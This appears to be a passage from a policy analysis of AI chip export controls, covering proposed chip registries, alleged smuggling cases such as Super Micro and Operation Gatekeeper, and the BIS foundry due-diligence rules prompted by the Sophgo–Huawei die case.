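The proposed registries would track each chip from manufacture to destruction. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* proposes recording serial numbers, successive owners, declared uses, locations and every transfer between organisations or across borders. Independent auditors would visit large data centres to compare the entries with the machines. A registry could also include each chip's public key, so that an auditor could verify a response signed by the chip.

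The companies that handle the chips would do most of the reporting. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) suggests requiring producers, sellers and resellers to report transfers, with help from foundries, packaging companies and cloud providers. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) would begin with the export licence, which would identify the chips, their recipient and any intended transfers. The paper would also require someone to verify the disposal of chips that an owner declares broken or obsolete. Otherwise, an owner could write off a working chip and secretly sell it.

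A registry's obvious weakness is that a smuggler won't report the sale. In the Malaysian case, a registry would have listed about 2,400 H100s at the shell company's rented space, even after they left for China. An inspector could still have used it to ask for each chip by number and to identify the company responsible. But the company's name is little use if it has no assets and its owners have disappeared. The registry would therefore work best if sellers also had to establish who was behind a new buyer before registering the transfer.

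**Cost.** *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) argues that chip producers and sellers are sophisticated companies that can track and report transfers. This is convincing for Nvidia and Dell, but less so for small resellers several steps down the chain. The number of chips shouldn't be an obstacle. Manufacturers produce millions of AI chips a year, while the European medicines system handles billions of transactions on much cheaper products. Even if registration cost $50 per chip, it would add only 0.1 percent to the price of a $50,000 H100.

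Mistakes in the records could cost more than the database itself. If 3 percent of the entries for a million chips were wrong, as many as 30,000 chips might appear to be missing or in the wrong place, and a diverted shipment of 2,400 would be easy to overlook among them. Investigators would need a much lower error rate or a quick way to resolve innocent discrepancies, such as requesting an attestation from the chip.

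**Confidentiality.** A full registry would show who is buying AI chips, how many they have and where they keep them. Competitors, thieves and foreign intelligence services would value this information. One answer is to give users different levels of access. A regulator could see the full history, while a prospective buyer would learn only whether the seller is the registered owner and whether anyone has reported the chip stolen. Private individuals also own some controlled chips, such as the RTX 4090. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* suggests limiting the registry to types or quantities of chips that raise fewer privacy concerns.

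Restricting access does less to address governments' concerns. Malaysia or the United Arab Emirates may not want a US agency to hold a detailed map of their computing capacity, and an international registry would need an operator that all its members trust.

Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence service is a partial alternative that already gives operators an inventory tied to individual GPUs. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* reported in November 2026 that cloud companies in the region had to enrol to become official Nvidia partners. Enrolment was otherwise voluntary, and Nvidia didn't automatically receive location data from every user. On 30 November Nvidia announced that it would also require the service for "neoclouds" (cloud companies that specialise in renting out AI chips) outside the United States. Reuters' *Nvidia to deploy tracking tech, appoint security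 executives to tighten chip oversight* reports that customers can use the service to verify the identity and location of their hardware for BIS audits.

The service covers more than 100,000 GPUs, which is few compared with the millions produced each year. TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* notes that Nvidia hasn't disclosed how it will enforce the requirement or penalise companies that ignore it. The inventory also depends on the operator installing the software, so it is weakest for chips that disappear before anyone installs them.

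A new registry would start without records of the many chips already sold. *The Closing Window* (2026) urges governments to identify existing stockpiles at home and abroad, and warns that tracking becomes harder as more chips go to small owners. It suggests limits on direct sales to small buyers, who would be encouraged to rent computing power instead. That would keep the hardware in fewer places but also make small companies more dependent on the large cloud providers.

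An incomplete registry could still be useful. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026) considers developers who try to avoid oversight by training an AI model across many sites. This is less efficient than using one large data centre, so they would need more chips. If most chips were in a registry, the developers would struggle to find enough unregistered ones.

Governments could require owners to declare the chips they already hold. Large cloud companies would probably comply, but people with smuggled chips would not. Marking the old chips is easier than it seems, because every H100 already contains a unique private key and Nvidia has kept the matching public key. But the registry would lack the name of each chip's current holder.

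## How have AI chips been diverted despite export paperwork?

In March 2026 US prosecutors charged three people connected with the server maker Super Micro with conspiring to send servers containing Nvidia chips to China without a licence. The alleged scheme used false end-user papers, a pass-through company and thousands of fake servers set out for inspectors. One defendant has pleaded guilty and another denies the charges. Most of the allegations remain untested at trial, but they give an unusually detailed account of how diverted chips can get past the checks that exporters and officials rely on.

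### The Super Micro case

The defendants are Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw, who co-founded Super Micro and sat on its board, Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang, a manager in its Taiwan office, and Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun, an outside broker whom prosecutors call a "fixer". According to the Justice Department's *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology*, the scheme worked as follows:

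1. Liaw and Chang worked with brokers who had customers in China. They told executives of a company in Southeast Asia, which the charges call "Company-1", to order servers in its own name.
2. The defendants and the executives produced false records showing that Company-1 would use the servers itself, so that Super Micro would approve the orders.
3. Super Micro shipped the servers, many of them assembled in the United States, to its site in Taiwan and then on to Company-1.
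4. A logistics company repacked the servers in unmarked boxes and sent them to China.

Company-1 bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers in 2024 and 2025, which is the most the scheme could have diverted through that company. Prosecutors allege that at least $510 million worth went to China between late April and mid-May 2025. If the allegations are true, the total was probably much higher, because that figure covers only a few weeks.

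Prosecutors haven't publicly named Company-1 or its customers. Tom's Hardware's *Super Micro smuggling co-conspirator pleads guilty to sending AI chips to China* reports that the company was based in Thailand and that the servers went to the Chinese technology company Alibaba, which denies receiving them.

### How the servers got past the checks

Super Micro's compliance staff became suspicious. As Company-1's orders grew, they put shipments on hold and began audits, according to *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026), a summary of the indictment. Liaw and Chang allegedly took steps to get the holds lifted. Chang allegedly arranged for a "friendly" auditor and helped produce false leases suggesting that Company-1 had enough data-centre space for everything it was buying.

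The leases had to account for a great deal of equipment. In another case, described below, a buyer paid about $281,000 per server with H100 chips. At that price, $2.5 billion would buy nearly 9,000 servers. Each can draw about 10 kilowatts, so running them all would take about 90 megawatts, enough for a large data centre. This estimate is rough because some of Company-1's servers contained newer chips. Comparing a customer's orders with its capacity was a sensible check, but it allegedly failed because the people under suspicion supplied the evidence of capacity.

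In August 2025 Super Micro audited a warehouse that Company-1 had rented. Prosecutors allege that the real servers had already gone to China and that the defendants had set out "dummy" servers, which were non-working replicas. The defendants allegedly used thousands of these at the sites where Company-1 was supposed to be storing its purchases.

The Commerce Department arranged its own inspection in December 2025. Before it took place, Sun and another broker allegedly unpacked some of the same dummies. They used a hair dryer to remove labels and serial-number stickers and attach them to the dummies and their boxes, then repacked everything. Surveillance cameras recorded them. The Indian Express' *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* adds that Sun allegedly made false statements to a Commerce Department officer during the inspection.

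An inspector could have found a perfect match between those stickers and the sales records, but trying to switch on a few of the machines would have exposed the dummies.

### Pleas and denials

On 8 October 2026, Sun pleaded guilty to conspiring to violate export controls, smuggle goods, defraud the United States and obstruct justice. Constantin (2026) reports in *Super Micro case 'fixer' pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China* that the plea was part of a deal with prosecutors and that Sun will be sentenced in September 2027. Liaw has pleaded not guilty, and Chang has not appeared in court. Liaw's trial was due to begin in November 2026. Patel (2026) reports in *Supermicro Smuggling Fixer Ting-Wei Sun Pleads Guilty in Nvidia Chip Case* that the court postponed it to March 2027 after Liaw's lawyer disclosed that Super Micro had received a grand jury subpoena that might matter to the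 defence.

Super Micro is not a defendant. The company said in *Super Micro Computer Issues Statement on Action by U.S. Attorney's Office* (2026) that the alleged conduct broke its policies and circumvented its controls. It has since cut ties with all three men, and it said in August that its current senior leaders had not known about the scheme. Some shareholders are suing the company, alleging that it hid how much it depended on illicit sales.

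Mint's *What to know about Super Micro Computer as Singapore probes alleged diversion* reports that Singapore is also investigating possible false declarations in server purchases. Its Home Affairs Ministry complained on 13 November that Super Micro had provided only limited cooperation, while the company said it had been responsive.

In Taiwan, investigators searched the homes of six people and, according to Tom's Hardware, some of Super Micro's offices. The company denies that anyone raided its premises and says it gave the police access to employees' workstations. Taiwanese prosecutors then indicted nine people in September 2026 over illegal exports of Nvidia's B300, a newer chip than any named in the American charges against Liaw, Chang and Sun.

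### Gatekeeper, Lui and the shipping papers

Operation Gatekeeper, a US investigation made public in December 2025, involved chips bought inside the United States. Alan Hao Hsu, a Houston-area businessman, and his company Hao Global admitted smuggling offences after exporting or trying to export at least $160 million worth of H100s and H200s between October 2024 and May 2025. The Justice Department's *U.S. Authorities Shut Down Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network* describes shipping papers that misstated both the goods and their recipients. According to KEDT's *Houston-area man pleads guilty to smuggling $160 million high-powered chips to China* (2025), Hsu bought the chips from a supplier in North Carolina, and one false description was "adapter modules, adapter cards and computer servers". A US attorney called Hao Global a shell company with virtually no assets. More than $50 million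 in transfers from China helped pay for the chips.

Prosecutors also charged two other men, Fanyue Gong and Benlin Yuan. Gong's alleged accomplices obtained chips through straw buyers, who buy on someone else's behalf, and claimed that the chips were for customers in the United States or in countries that didn't require a licence. At several American warehouses, people working for Gong allegedly replaced the Nvidia labels with those of an invented company, "SANDKYAN", and prepared the chips for export as generic computer parts. Yuan allegedly helped organise inspectors to examine the relabelled chips for a Hong Kong logistics company, and agreed to tell the inspectors not to mention China. After federal authorities detained some equipment, he allegedly led discussions about what story to tell to get it back.

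The third large American case involves Greg Lui, who owned Earthmade Computer, a small technology company near Los Angeles. A grand jury indicted him on 29 September 2026, and the Justice Department's *California Man Arrested for Smuggling More Than $300 Million in Export-Controlled Computer* (2026) announced his arrest two days later. Prosecutors allege that in 2023 and 2024 he bought servers for supposed users in Malaysia and Singapore and sent the servers to China, where the buyers included the Chinese government.

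One of Lui's orders was for 27 servers with H100 chips, costing about $7.6 million in total. Los Angeles Times' *California man's smuggling scheme sent $300 million in AI hardware to China* (2026) describes a packing list that showed the shipment going from the Los Angeles area to Kuala Lumpur. Soon afterwards, an alleged accomplice emailed a Malaysian government official that all 27 servers had gone to China. The packing list may have been accurate, because it covered only the first part of the journey.

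The table compares these cases. Apart from what Hsu and Sun have admitted, its contents are allegations.

| Case | False document or label | Check it got past | What exposed it, or the main evidence | Legal status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Super Micro: $2.5 billion in sales, at least $510 million of it diverted | Records naming Company-1 as the user, false leases, serial numbers on dummy servers | Super Micro's approval of the orders | Surveillance video, encrypted messages | Sun pleaded guilty, Liaw pleaded not guilty, Chang has not appeared |
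| Gatekeeper, Hsu: $160 million, including attempted exports | Shipping papers with false goods and recipients | The American supplier's sale and, for some shipments, export | Seized chips, transfers from China | Hsu and his company pleaded guilty in October 2025 |
| Gatekeeper, Gong and Yuan | False statements about customers, "SANDKYAN" labels, papers for generic computer parts | Sales to straw buyers | Detained goods, conversations about a cover story | Police arrested both in late 2025 |
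| Lui: more than $300 million | Papers naming users in Malaysia and Singapore | The sellers' checks on the buyer, with no licence then needed for either country | Bank records, the email to a Malaysian official | Arrested on 1 October 2026, awaiting trial |

In *Chinese National and Two U.S. Citizens Charged with Conspiring to Smuggle*, the Justice Department accuses three people of seeking millions of dollars' worth of controlled chips from a California hardware company to ship to China, also through Thailand.

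### Genuine chips and false buyers

The goods in all the cases in the table were genuine, so tests for counterfeits would have found nothing wrong. The false information was about who was buying the servers and where they were going.

The dummy servers were imitations meant to deceive inspectors, not the Chinese customers. Counterfeiters usually relabel a cheap chip to make it look better, but Gong's workers allegedly put an obscure name, "SANDKYAN", on expensive chips so that nobody would notice them. Physical examination can help in both situations, since a customs officer who recognises an H100 in a box of "generic computer parts" has good reason to stop it. But if the papers correctly describe a server bound for Kuala Lumpur, opening the box won't reveal a plan to send it on to Shenzhen.

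Much of the evidence in these cases came from outside the export paperwork. Kovar (2026), in *Feds Arrest Solution Provider Owner In Alleged $300M GPU Server Smuggling Scheme*, reports that Earthmade received more than $176 million from two Malaysian shipping companies between January and October 2024. Shipping companies normally move other people's goods, so it is odd for them to pay for servers supposedly meant for someone else. In Hsu's case, the money came from China, although the export papers concealed the chips' destination. Payment records are harder to falsify than end-user statements because a bank keeps its own copy.

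However, a seller sees only the payments it receives, and usually only an investigator with legal powers can trace the money further back or read private messages. Such investigations take time. Lui's indictment came about two years after the last of the alleged exports, and the Super Micro charges came ten months after the shipments of spring 2025. The Gatekeeper investigators acted sooner and seized more than $50 million in Nvidia products and cash. A US attorney said they also prevented about $100 million worth of chips from leaving the country.

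Sellers could have seen some of the warning signs before they shipped anything. Hao Global had almost no assets, and Company-1's purchases were growing so fast that Super Micro's staff intervened. But if the charges against Liaw and Chang are true, the people who overruled the compliance staff were also running the scheme.

### The Megaspeed dispute

Megaspeed is a Singapore-based company that rents out computing power. According to Bloomberg reporting cited in The Straits Times' *US probes if Alice Huang helped smuggle Super Micro products*, it was the largest buyer of Nvidia chips in Southeast Asia, and the US Justice Department is investigating it over suspected smuggling. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing. It says it complies with the rules and has hired outside lawyers to look into the allegations.

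Nvidia defended Megaspeed in October 2025, saying its staff had visited several Megaspeed sites and found a commercial cloud business of a kind that US export rules allowed. This is some evidence in Megaspeed's favour, but its strength depends on what the staff counted. Seeing working chips at several sites would not show that every chip Megaspeed had bought was still there. To show that, Nvidia would have to match the individual units it found against those it had sold.

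Companies like Megaspeed are suspected both of sending chips to China and of keeping chips abroad for Chinese customers to use over the internet. Senate Banking Committee chair Tim Scott raised both concerns at a hearing on 3 December 2026 (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). A full count of the hardware could settle whether chips were sent to China, but it would do little to detect remote use, because a chip used remotely is still at its recorded location. Remote use was also largely lawful until the new licensing rule of November 2026.

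It is unclear whether any of Megaspeed's chips went to China, or whether the company is connected to the Super Micro case. The Straits Times reports that prosecutors in Manhattan are examining whether a former Megaspeed executive, or entities linked to her, helped smuggle Super Micro products. Super Micro says Megaspeed has never been its customer.

### How many chips have reached China?

Court cases reveal only the smuggling that investigators have found, so researchers have to estimate the rest. Three estimates use different units and periods:

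- Grunewald and Fist estimated from public evidence that smugglers brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a median of 140,000.
- The Financial Times reported in July 2025 that at least $1 billion worth of Nvidia's advanced chips had reached China in the previous three months. It based this on sales contracts, company filings and people with knowledge of the deals, so it is a minimum for the trade that reporters could document.
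- Epoch AI's estimate of 660,000 H100-equivalents (range 290,000 to 1.6 million) is a cumulative total up to the end of 2025. A newer chip such as the B200 counts as more than one H100, so the number of physical chips would be lower.

A rough calculation from the court cases shows why the ranges are so wide. The Super Micro, Lui and Hsu cases together involve about $2.96 billion of hardware. Lui's order of 27 servers works out to about $35,000 per H100, assuming the usual eight per server and including the cost of the rest of the machine. At that price, $2.96 billion would buy about 85,000 H100s.

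If investigators have found 85,000 smuggled chips, Epoch AI's median estimate of the total implies that they have found about 13 percent of them. Its lower bound implies 29 percent, and its upper bound 5 percent. Nobody has measured the actual share, and all three values are plausible.

Even *N* is uncertain. It includes exports that Hsu attempted but didn't complete, and all of Company-1's purchases, although prosecutors have quantified only the diversions in spring 2025, at $510 million. The Super Micro case alone raises *N* more than sixfold, from about 13,000, which is a good reason not to treat the known cases as a representative sample.

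### What Nvidia said about smuggling

In May 2025 Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, said there was no evidence of any diversion of AI chips, and noted that one of the company's newest systems weighed nearly two tons. According to charges brought ten months later, at least $510 million worth of Super Micro servers had gone to China in the weeks around his statement. Weight does little to stop smugglers who ship servers as ordinary freight with false papers.

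Nvidia was still sceptical in December 2025, when it called reports of such smuggling schemes "far-fetched", according to Gizmodo. That month, Sun allegedly prepared the dummy servers for the Commerce Department's inspection, and the US government announced Operation Gatekeeper.

A year later, on 3 December, Huang told the Senate Banking Committee that he now believed computers with Nvidia chips were being smuggled, according to PBS News's *3 takeaways from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026). He also admitted that Nvidia sees little of what happens after a resale. This makes the earlier statements much less reassuring, because a company in that position would have little evidence of diversion even if it were common.

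Elizabeth Warren, the committee's senior Democrat, accused Huang of repeatedly lying to the public and to Nvidia's investors to justify chip sales to China. Huang maintained that Nvidia had complied with the export controls. Newsweek's *Jensen Huang hearing* (2026) reports that a Justice Department official said the department had no evidence of wrongdoing by Huang or the company. The committee is still investigating, and Scott said he would demand that Nvidia preserve all its records on the matter.

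## How can a regulator tell who designed and made an AI chip?

In October 2024 the Canadian firm TechInsights, which takes electronics apart to study them, opened an Ascend 910B, one of Huawei's main AI processors. It found a die made by TSMC, although US export rules had cut Huawei off from TSMC in 2020. TSMC's records listed the customer as Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer. The teardown identified the die's manufacturer, but only after the chip was in a finished product.

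### The order from Sophgo

TechInsights told TSMC what it had found. The die matched one that Sophgo had ordered, so TSMC stopped its shipments to Sophgo and notified the US Commerce Department. TSMC said it had not supplied Huawei since September 2020. Huawei said TSMC had made no chips for it since the restrictions took effect. Sophgo, which has ties to the cryptocurrency-mining company Bitmain, said it had never dealt with Huawei directly or indirectly, and sent TSMC a report in its defence. None of these statements explains how the die got into Huawei's processor.

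In November 2024 the Commerce Department ordered TSMC to stop shipping advanced AI chips to Chinese customers. Two months later BIS added 16 companies, including Sophgo, to its Entity List, which names companies that exporters may not supply without a licence. Reuters reported in April 2025 that an investigation could lead to a penalty of $1 billion or more for TSMC. Apparently no penalty has been announced so far.

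Gregory Allen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a think tank in Washington, put the number of TSMC dies at more than two million. Lennart Heim, then at the research organisation RAND, estimated nearly three million. An Ascend 910B has roughly a third of the computing performance of an H100, so two to three million dies could provide as much computing performance as 650,000 to one million H100s. The lower figure is close to Epoch AI's median estimate for all the chips smuggled into China by the end of 2025. The dies probably contributed less than this, because some would have failed in packaging and Huawei needed scarce memory to go with them. Even so, one dishonest foundry customer may have damaged the export controls about as much as several years of smuggling.

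### Why a foundry may not know what it is making

To make a chip, a foundry needs a file from the designer that describes the shapes on every layer. BIS (2025) gave two reasons why the foundry often can't easily work out from this file what the chip does. Contracts can forbid the foundry to analyse confidential parts of the design, and even with full access it is hard to calculate a chip's performance from the file.

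Comparing designs may be easier than calculating performance. TSMC had manufactured an earlier Ascend processor before the 2020 restrictions, so it had once held a Huawei design from the same family. Software might have found blocks of circuitry shared between that design and the Sophgo order, if TSMC's contracts allowed the comparison and Huawei had not redrawn those blocks.

A customer can also order dies that are each too small to count as an AI chip, then hire a different company to join several of them in one package. The foundry may never see the finished product.

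From October 2023, BIS told foundries to treat a product as suspicious if it had more than 50 billion transistors and high-bandwidth memory, the fast stacked memory that AI chips use. But BIS later concluded that chips with fewer than 50 billion transistors could also exceed the control threshold. For those chips, the foundry had little evidence beyond the customer's word. CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework and the Foundry Due Diligence Rule* confirms that foundries found it very hard to detect customers who misstated a chip's performance.

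### The presumption of January 2025

BIS responded with the foundry due-diligence rule, published in January 2025. Foundries and packaging companies had to comply from the end of that month. The rule reverses the burden of proof, so BIS presumes that any advanced logic chip these companies want to export is a controlled AI chip for data centres (category 3A090.a) until someone shows otherwise.

A chip counts as "advanced" here if the foundry made it with a 16/14-nanometre or finer process, or with transistors that aren't flat. This covers a very wide range of chips for phones, cars and networks as well as AI. ArentFox Schiff, a law firm, points out that some chips are exempt from the licence requirement if nobody designed or marketed them for data centres. A foundry can't rely on that exemption while its chips are presumed to be for data centres.

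There were three ways to overcome the presumption:

1. **The designer is approved or authorised.** Approved designers have passed a US government review. The first list had 33 companies, including Nvidia, AMD, Apple and Intel. BIS accepts their statements about a chip's performance, although a chip that exceeds the limits still needs whatever licence applies to it. Authorised designers haven't yet passed the review but have their headquarters in Taiwan or one of the countries in BIS's groups A:1 and A:5, which are mostly US allies. They must not be in, or have an ultimate parent in, Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, such as China. They must also agree to give the foundry information that it passes on to BIS.
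2. **The foundry packages the chip itself and attests to its size.** It must do the packaging outside Macau and the embargoed countries, and state that the finished package has fewer than 30 billion transistors.
3. **An approved packaging company attests to the same thing.** BIS named 24 of these at first, including ASE, Amkor and the packaging operations of TSMC and Samsung.

For comparison, an H100 has 80 billion transistors. The limit rises to 35 billion for exports in 2027 and to 40 billion from 2029, but only for packages without high-bandwidth memory. BIS gives no separate figure for 2028.

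The foundry estimates the number of transistors in a package by multiplying the area of each die by the number of transistors that its manufacturing process can fit into a square millimetre, then adding up the results. This usually overstates the count, because designers don't fill every part of a die as densely as the process allows. But the foundry already knows the area and the density, so it doesn't need the customer's help.

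### A chip passes through the rule

Suppose a Malaysian company designs a chip for network switches in 2025. The company has no Chinese parent and isn't on the approved list. TSMC makes the 250-square-millimetre die on a process that fits 90 million transistors into a square millimetre.

The process is finer than 16 nanometres, so BIS presumes that this is an AI chip. The company can't become an authorised designer because Malaysia is in neither eligible country group. The remaining test is the transistor count, which is 90 million × 250, or 22.5 billion. If TSMC or an approved packaging company puts a single die in each package, it can attest that the total is below 30 billion, and the presumption no longer applies.

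If the designer wants two dies in each package, the total is 45 billion transistors, and the presumption stands even though the product may be an ordinary network chip. It would still stand under the higher limit from 2029. It also stands if the designer sends a single die to a cheaper packaging company that BIS hasn't approved. The chip would be just as small, but nobody whose word BIS accepts would have confirmed its transistor count.

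A large AI die can't pass this way, because at the same density a die reaches 30 billion transistors at about 333 square millimetres, and the die in Huawei's Ascend is considerably larger. As a Chinese company, Sophgo also could not have become an approved or authorised designer. TSMC would therefore have had to treat the order as one for controlled AI chips, whatever Sophgo said about the chips' performance.

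The rule counts transistors per package, so a designer could still stay below the limit by spreading the work across several small packages on one circuit board. The resulting AI system would be worse, because moving data between packages is slower and uses more power than moving it within one, but it might still be useful.

### What foundries report

BIS requires foundries to report quarterly on authorised designers because it hasn't vetted those designers itself. For each designer, the foundry gives a name, address and contact, and lists the relevant chips it sold that quarter by product name, quantity and, if known, model number. The report for the quarter that ended on 31 October was due by 30 November.

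The foundry also completes a questionnaire about whether the designer is a legitimate business, whether anyone in the deal is on a US government list of restricted parties, and whether there are other warning signs, such as a freight company as the final destination or a customer that seems to be paying too much. The foundry must investigate any worrying answer before it goes ahead.

BIS placed this duty on foundries because only a handful can make such chips, while many companies design or package them. The reports could help BIS notice an unknown designer that suddenly orders hundreds of thousands of dies. They are less useful for detecting an established company that orders a plausible quantity on someone else's behalf.

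Authorised status was meant to be temporary. Designers originally had until 13 April 2026 to apply for approval, but BIS (2026) extended the deadline to 31 December. After that, applicants may count as authorised for 180 days. A company that applies on the last day would keep its status until late June 2027 and then need approval.

### What changed in November 2026

Companies willing to hide their ownership could get around the limit on transistor count. According to *美, 동남아 우회 AI칩 '패스트트랙' 닫았다…韓 파운드리·후공정 악영향 우려* (이, 2026), a Korean trade press report, the US government wanted to stop Chinese-funded shell companies in Southeast Asia from splitting AI chips into parts below the limit and ordering them from Korean and Taiwanese foundries.

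BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), the rule that took effect on 19 November, therefore removed the second and third routes for many designers. A foundry or approved packaging company can no longer clear a chip by attesting to its size if the designer or its ultimate parent's headquarters is in a listed country. The list covers country groups D:1, D:4 and D:5, which include China and Russia, and the five countries, including Malaysia, that BIS added to its licensing rules at the same time. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) notes that either location can be enough to close these routes.

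The Malaysian network chip would no longer pass, even though TSMC can still confirm that it has 22.5 billion transistors. Either the designer now has to get approval from BIS, or the foundry has to get a licence.

The November rule also created a licence requirement that depends on who designed the chip. The 2025 presumption determined how to classify a chip, but other rules determined whether it needed a licence. The worldwide licence requirement came from the AI Diffusion Rule, but BIS announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce that rule. It was then unclear what a foundry had to do if the presumption stood but the chip was going to, for example, a packaging company in Taiwan. The November rule formally abolished the AI Diffusion Rule. According to National Law Review, foundries and packaging companies now need a licence to send a 3A090.a chip anywhere if its designer is neither approved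 nor authorised.

The effect depends on where the designer is based:

| Designer | Can it be authorised? | Can a transistor count clear its chip? | What remains for a data-centre chip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Based in Taiwan or an A:1 or A:5 country, with no parent in Macau or an embargoed country | Yes, for now | Generally yes | Authorised status, then approval |
| Based in Malaysia, Singapore or another of the five added countries | No | No | Approval or a licence |
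| Based in China, or with a Chinese parent | No | No | A licence |

Israel has many chip designers, but they can't get the temporary authorised status because only companies in Taiwan or the two eligible groups of countries qualify. Holland & Knight expects immediate disruption for those that design advanced AI chips, unless BIS has already approved them. Israeli designers are excluded because of their location, not because the US government is accusing them of anything.

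These changes make the identity of the designer more important than the physical properties of the chip. This stops companies from using small dies to avoid the controls, but enforcement now depends on who owns a company, which a laboratory cannot measure. A shell company may now lie about its owners instead of its chip. BIS expects foundries to look for direct and indirect Chinese ownership or control, and approval involves a government review, which is much harder to pass with only a website and a rented office. But Sophgo was a real chip designer and openly Chinese, and a review of its shareholders might not have revealed who was behind the order.

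### Which evidence can an outsider check?

A regulator can use several kinds of evidence about a chip. They differ in when they become available and how much the regulator has to trust the companies involved.

| Evidence | What it can establish | Can someone independent check it? |
|---|---|---|
| The designer's statement | What the designer claims about performance and customers | Performance, once working chips exist. The true customer is much harder |
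| The design file | Which circuits the chip contains, and whether they resemble an earlier design | Only with access to the file and the skill to interpret it |
| The transistor count | Whether the package is large enough to be a likely AI chip | Yes, by measuring the dies in a finished chip |
| A performance test | Whether the chip exceeds the control thresholds | Yes, with a working chip and suitable software |
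| Opening the chip | Who manufactured the die, and sometimes whose design it resembles | Yes, by a laboratory that can obtain one |

The transistor count has an advantage over the other evidence available before shipment, because a laboratory can later expose a false figure. It can open the package, measure each die, identify the process from the size of its features and recalculate the count. If it finds two dies where the packaging company attested to one, the company will have to explain the discrepancy. This possibility deters false figures only if BIS obtains and opens some of the chips, and the 2025 rule doesn't establish a routine programme for that. BIS relies instead on choosing trustworthy companies and on their fear of losing approved status.

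Performance tests measure what the export controls are meant to limit. Under a January 2026 BIS rule in the Federal Register, exporters can apply to sell certain less powerful AI chips to China, but an independent laboratory must test the chips' performance first. However, a foundry can't test a chip before making it, and a seller could use software settings to make a sample look slower than it is. The tester would need to know that nobody can reverse those settings later.

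Opening the chip exposed the Sophgo order and didn't require the cooperation of Huawei, Sophgo or TSMC. But an investigator would have needed other evidence to prove a link between Sophgo and Huawei, such as payments, emails or shipping records.

The best time to catch a diverted design is before production, when the only evidence is the design file and the customer's paperwork. A foundry could let an independent examiner compare new orders with designs from restricted companies, without giving the files to the government. The comparison would be technically difficult because designers use many of the same licensed blocks, and foundries would worry about losing customers who fear for their secrets. It would still check who designed a chip more directly than asking about the address of the company that ordered it.

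### The arguments over the foundry rules

The rules cover many chips that have nothing to do with AI. BIS's first list of approved designers included Boeing, Tesla and the payments company Block. Large companies like these have the money to apply for approval and wait. A start-up may have one product and only enough money for a few more months, and its foundry may prefer a customer whose chips don't require this work.

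The same problem affects packaging. A designer that depends on a transistor count has to use its foundry or an approved packaging company, so a small packaging company that isn't approved may lose business without having done anything wrong. The Korean trade press report named six Korean companies on the list, including Samsung, and described worries that the November changes would hurt their trade with designers in Southeast Asia. Smaller designers without approved status had been the main users of the routes BIS closed.

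It is also unclear whether BIS can vet so many companies. It expected the 2025 rule to add only 375 licence applications a year, but it made that estimate before the November rule required approval or a licence for more designers. Postponing the approval deadline by more than eight months gave companies time, but it also extended the period in which BIS accepted designers it hadn't reviewed. The November rule is already in force, though companies can comment on it until 19 January 2027.

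BIS defends the rules by arguing that the old system relied on the party with the strongest reason to lie. It says companies in China and elsewhere have persistently used intermediaries and shell companies to evade the controls. The foundry knows which process it uses and how large the die is, so a rule based on those facts is harder to cheat than one based on promised performance. The burden also falls mainly on a few very large companies.

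This argument is strong for the 2025 rule. Foundries already had the information, and a check that stopped even one order like Sophgo's would justify a lot of paperwork. The argument is weaker for the complete removal of transistor counts in the five added countries, because a package with five billion transistors is very unlikely to be a useful AI chip, whoever owns the designer. BIS could have kept the attestation route for these designers with a much lower limit. That would have spared the smallest chips and made it impractical to split up a large one. But a lower limit would also encourage evaders to use even smaller dies, and a simple ban is easier to enforce. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) describes making Chinese-designed chips at foreign foundries as one of three routes to AI computing power that the rule is meant to close, alongside smuggling and remote access.

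### Country of origin

Importers also have to declare a chip's country of origin, but a regulator can learn little from this about who designed it. A typical AI chip might have an American designer, a Taiwanese foundry and a packaging company in Malaysia, and customs authorities don't agree on which step determines its origin. US customs has generally used the country where the chip was packaged. In April 2025 China's semiconductor industry association told importers that Chinese customs would use the country where the wafer was made. An importer could therefore correctly declare the same chip as Malaysian in the US and Taiwanese in China.

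Tariffs have made these declarations more important. The Business Times' *The opportunity for Singapore in tighter export controls* reports that authorities in Southeast Asia are checking them more closely, and that some exporters who relied on their suppliers' statements could not prove their claims. Foundry and packaging records would usually show whether such a claim is true, but a small exporter may not have access to them.

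US export controls can apply to an AI chip regardless of where it was made. BIS claims jurisdiction over foreign-made AI chips that companies produce with American technology, which is why it could restrict what TSMC makes in Taiwan. Customs could not have learned of a Sophgo chip's connection to Huawei from an accurate "made in Taiwan" label.

### The ban on chips from three Chinese makers

US government buyers will soon have to consider who made a chip, regardless of its performance. From 23 December 2027, Section 5949 of the defence authorisation act for fiscal 2023 will bar federal agencies from buying electronics that contain chips from the Chinese foundry SMIC, the Chinese memory makers CXMT and YMTC, or their subsidiaries and affiliates. Agencies don't have to remove equipment they already own.

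Suppliers will have to certify that their products don't contain these chips. They must also tell the government within 60 days of discovering or suspecting that a product does. Congress left the detailed contract terms to the officials who write federal purchasing rules, and they began by asking industry for comments in May 2024.

Complicated products will be difficult to certify. An AI server contains hundreds of chips besides its GPUs, including cheap ones that control fans and power supplies. A server maker may know which company sold it a power controller but not which foundry made the die inside. Under the act, it can rely on its suppliers' certifications without commissioning an independent audit. This keeps the cost down, but one false statement from a small supplier could pass through every company above it, as a forged record did with the titanium in Boeing and Airbus jets.

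An agency that doubts a certification can still check it by taking a server apart and having a laboratory open the suspect chips. Even if a die has no logo, features of the production process can help identify the foundry. Testing a few servers from each large purchase would cost little compared with the contract and would give suppliers a reason to ask their own suppliers where the dies came from.

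## How should inspectors check that chips are still where they were sent?

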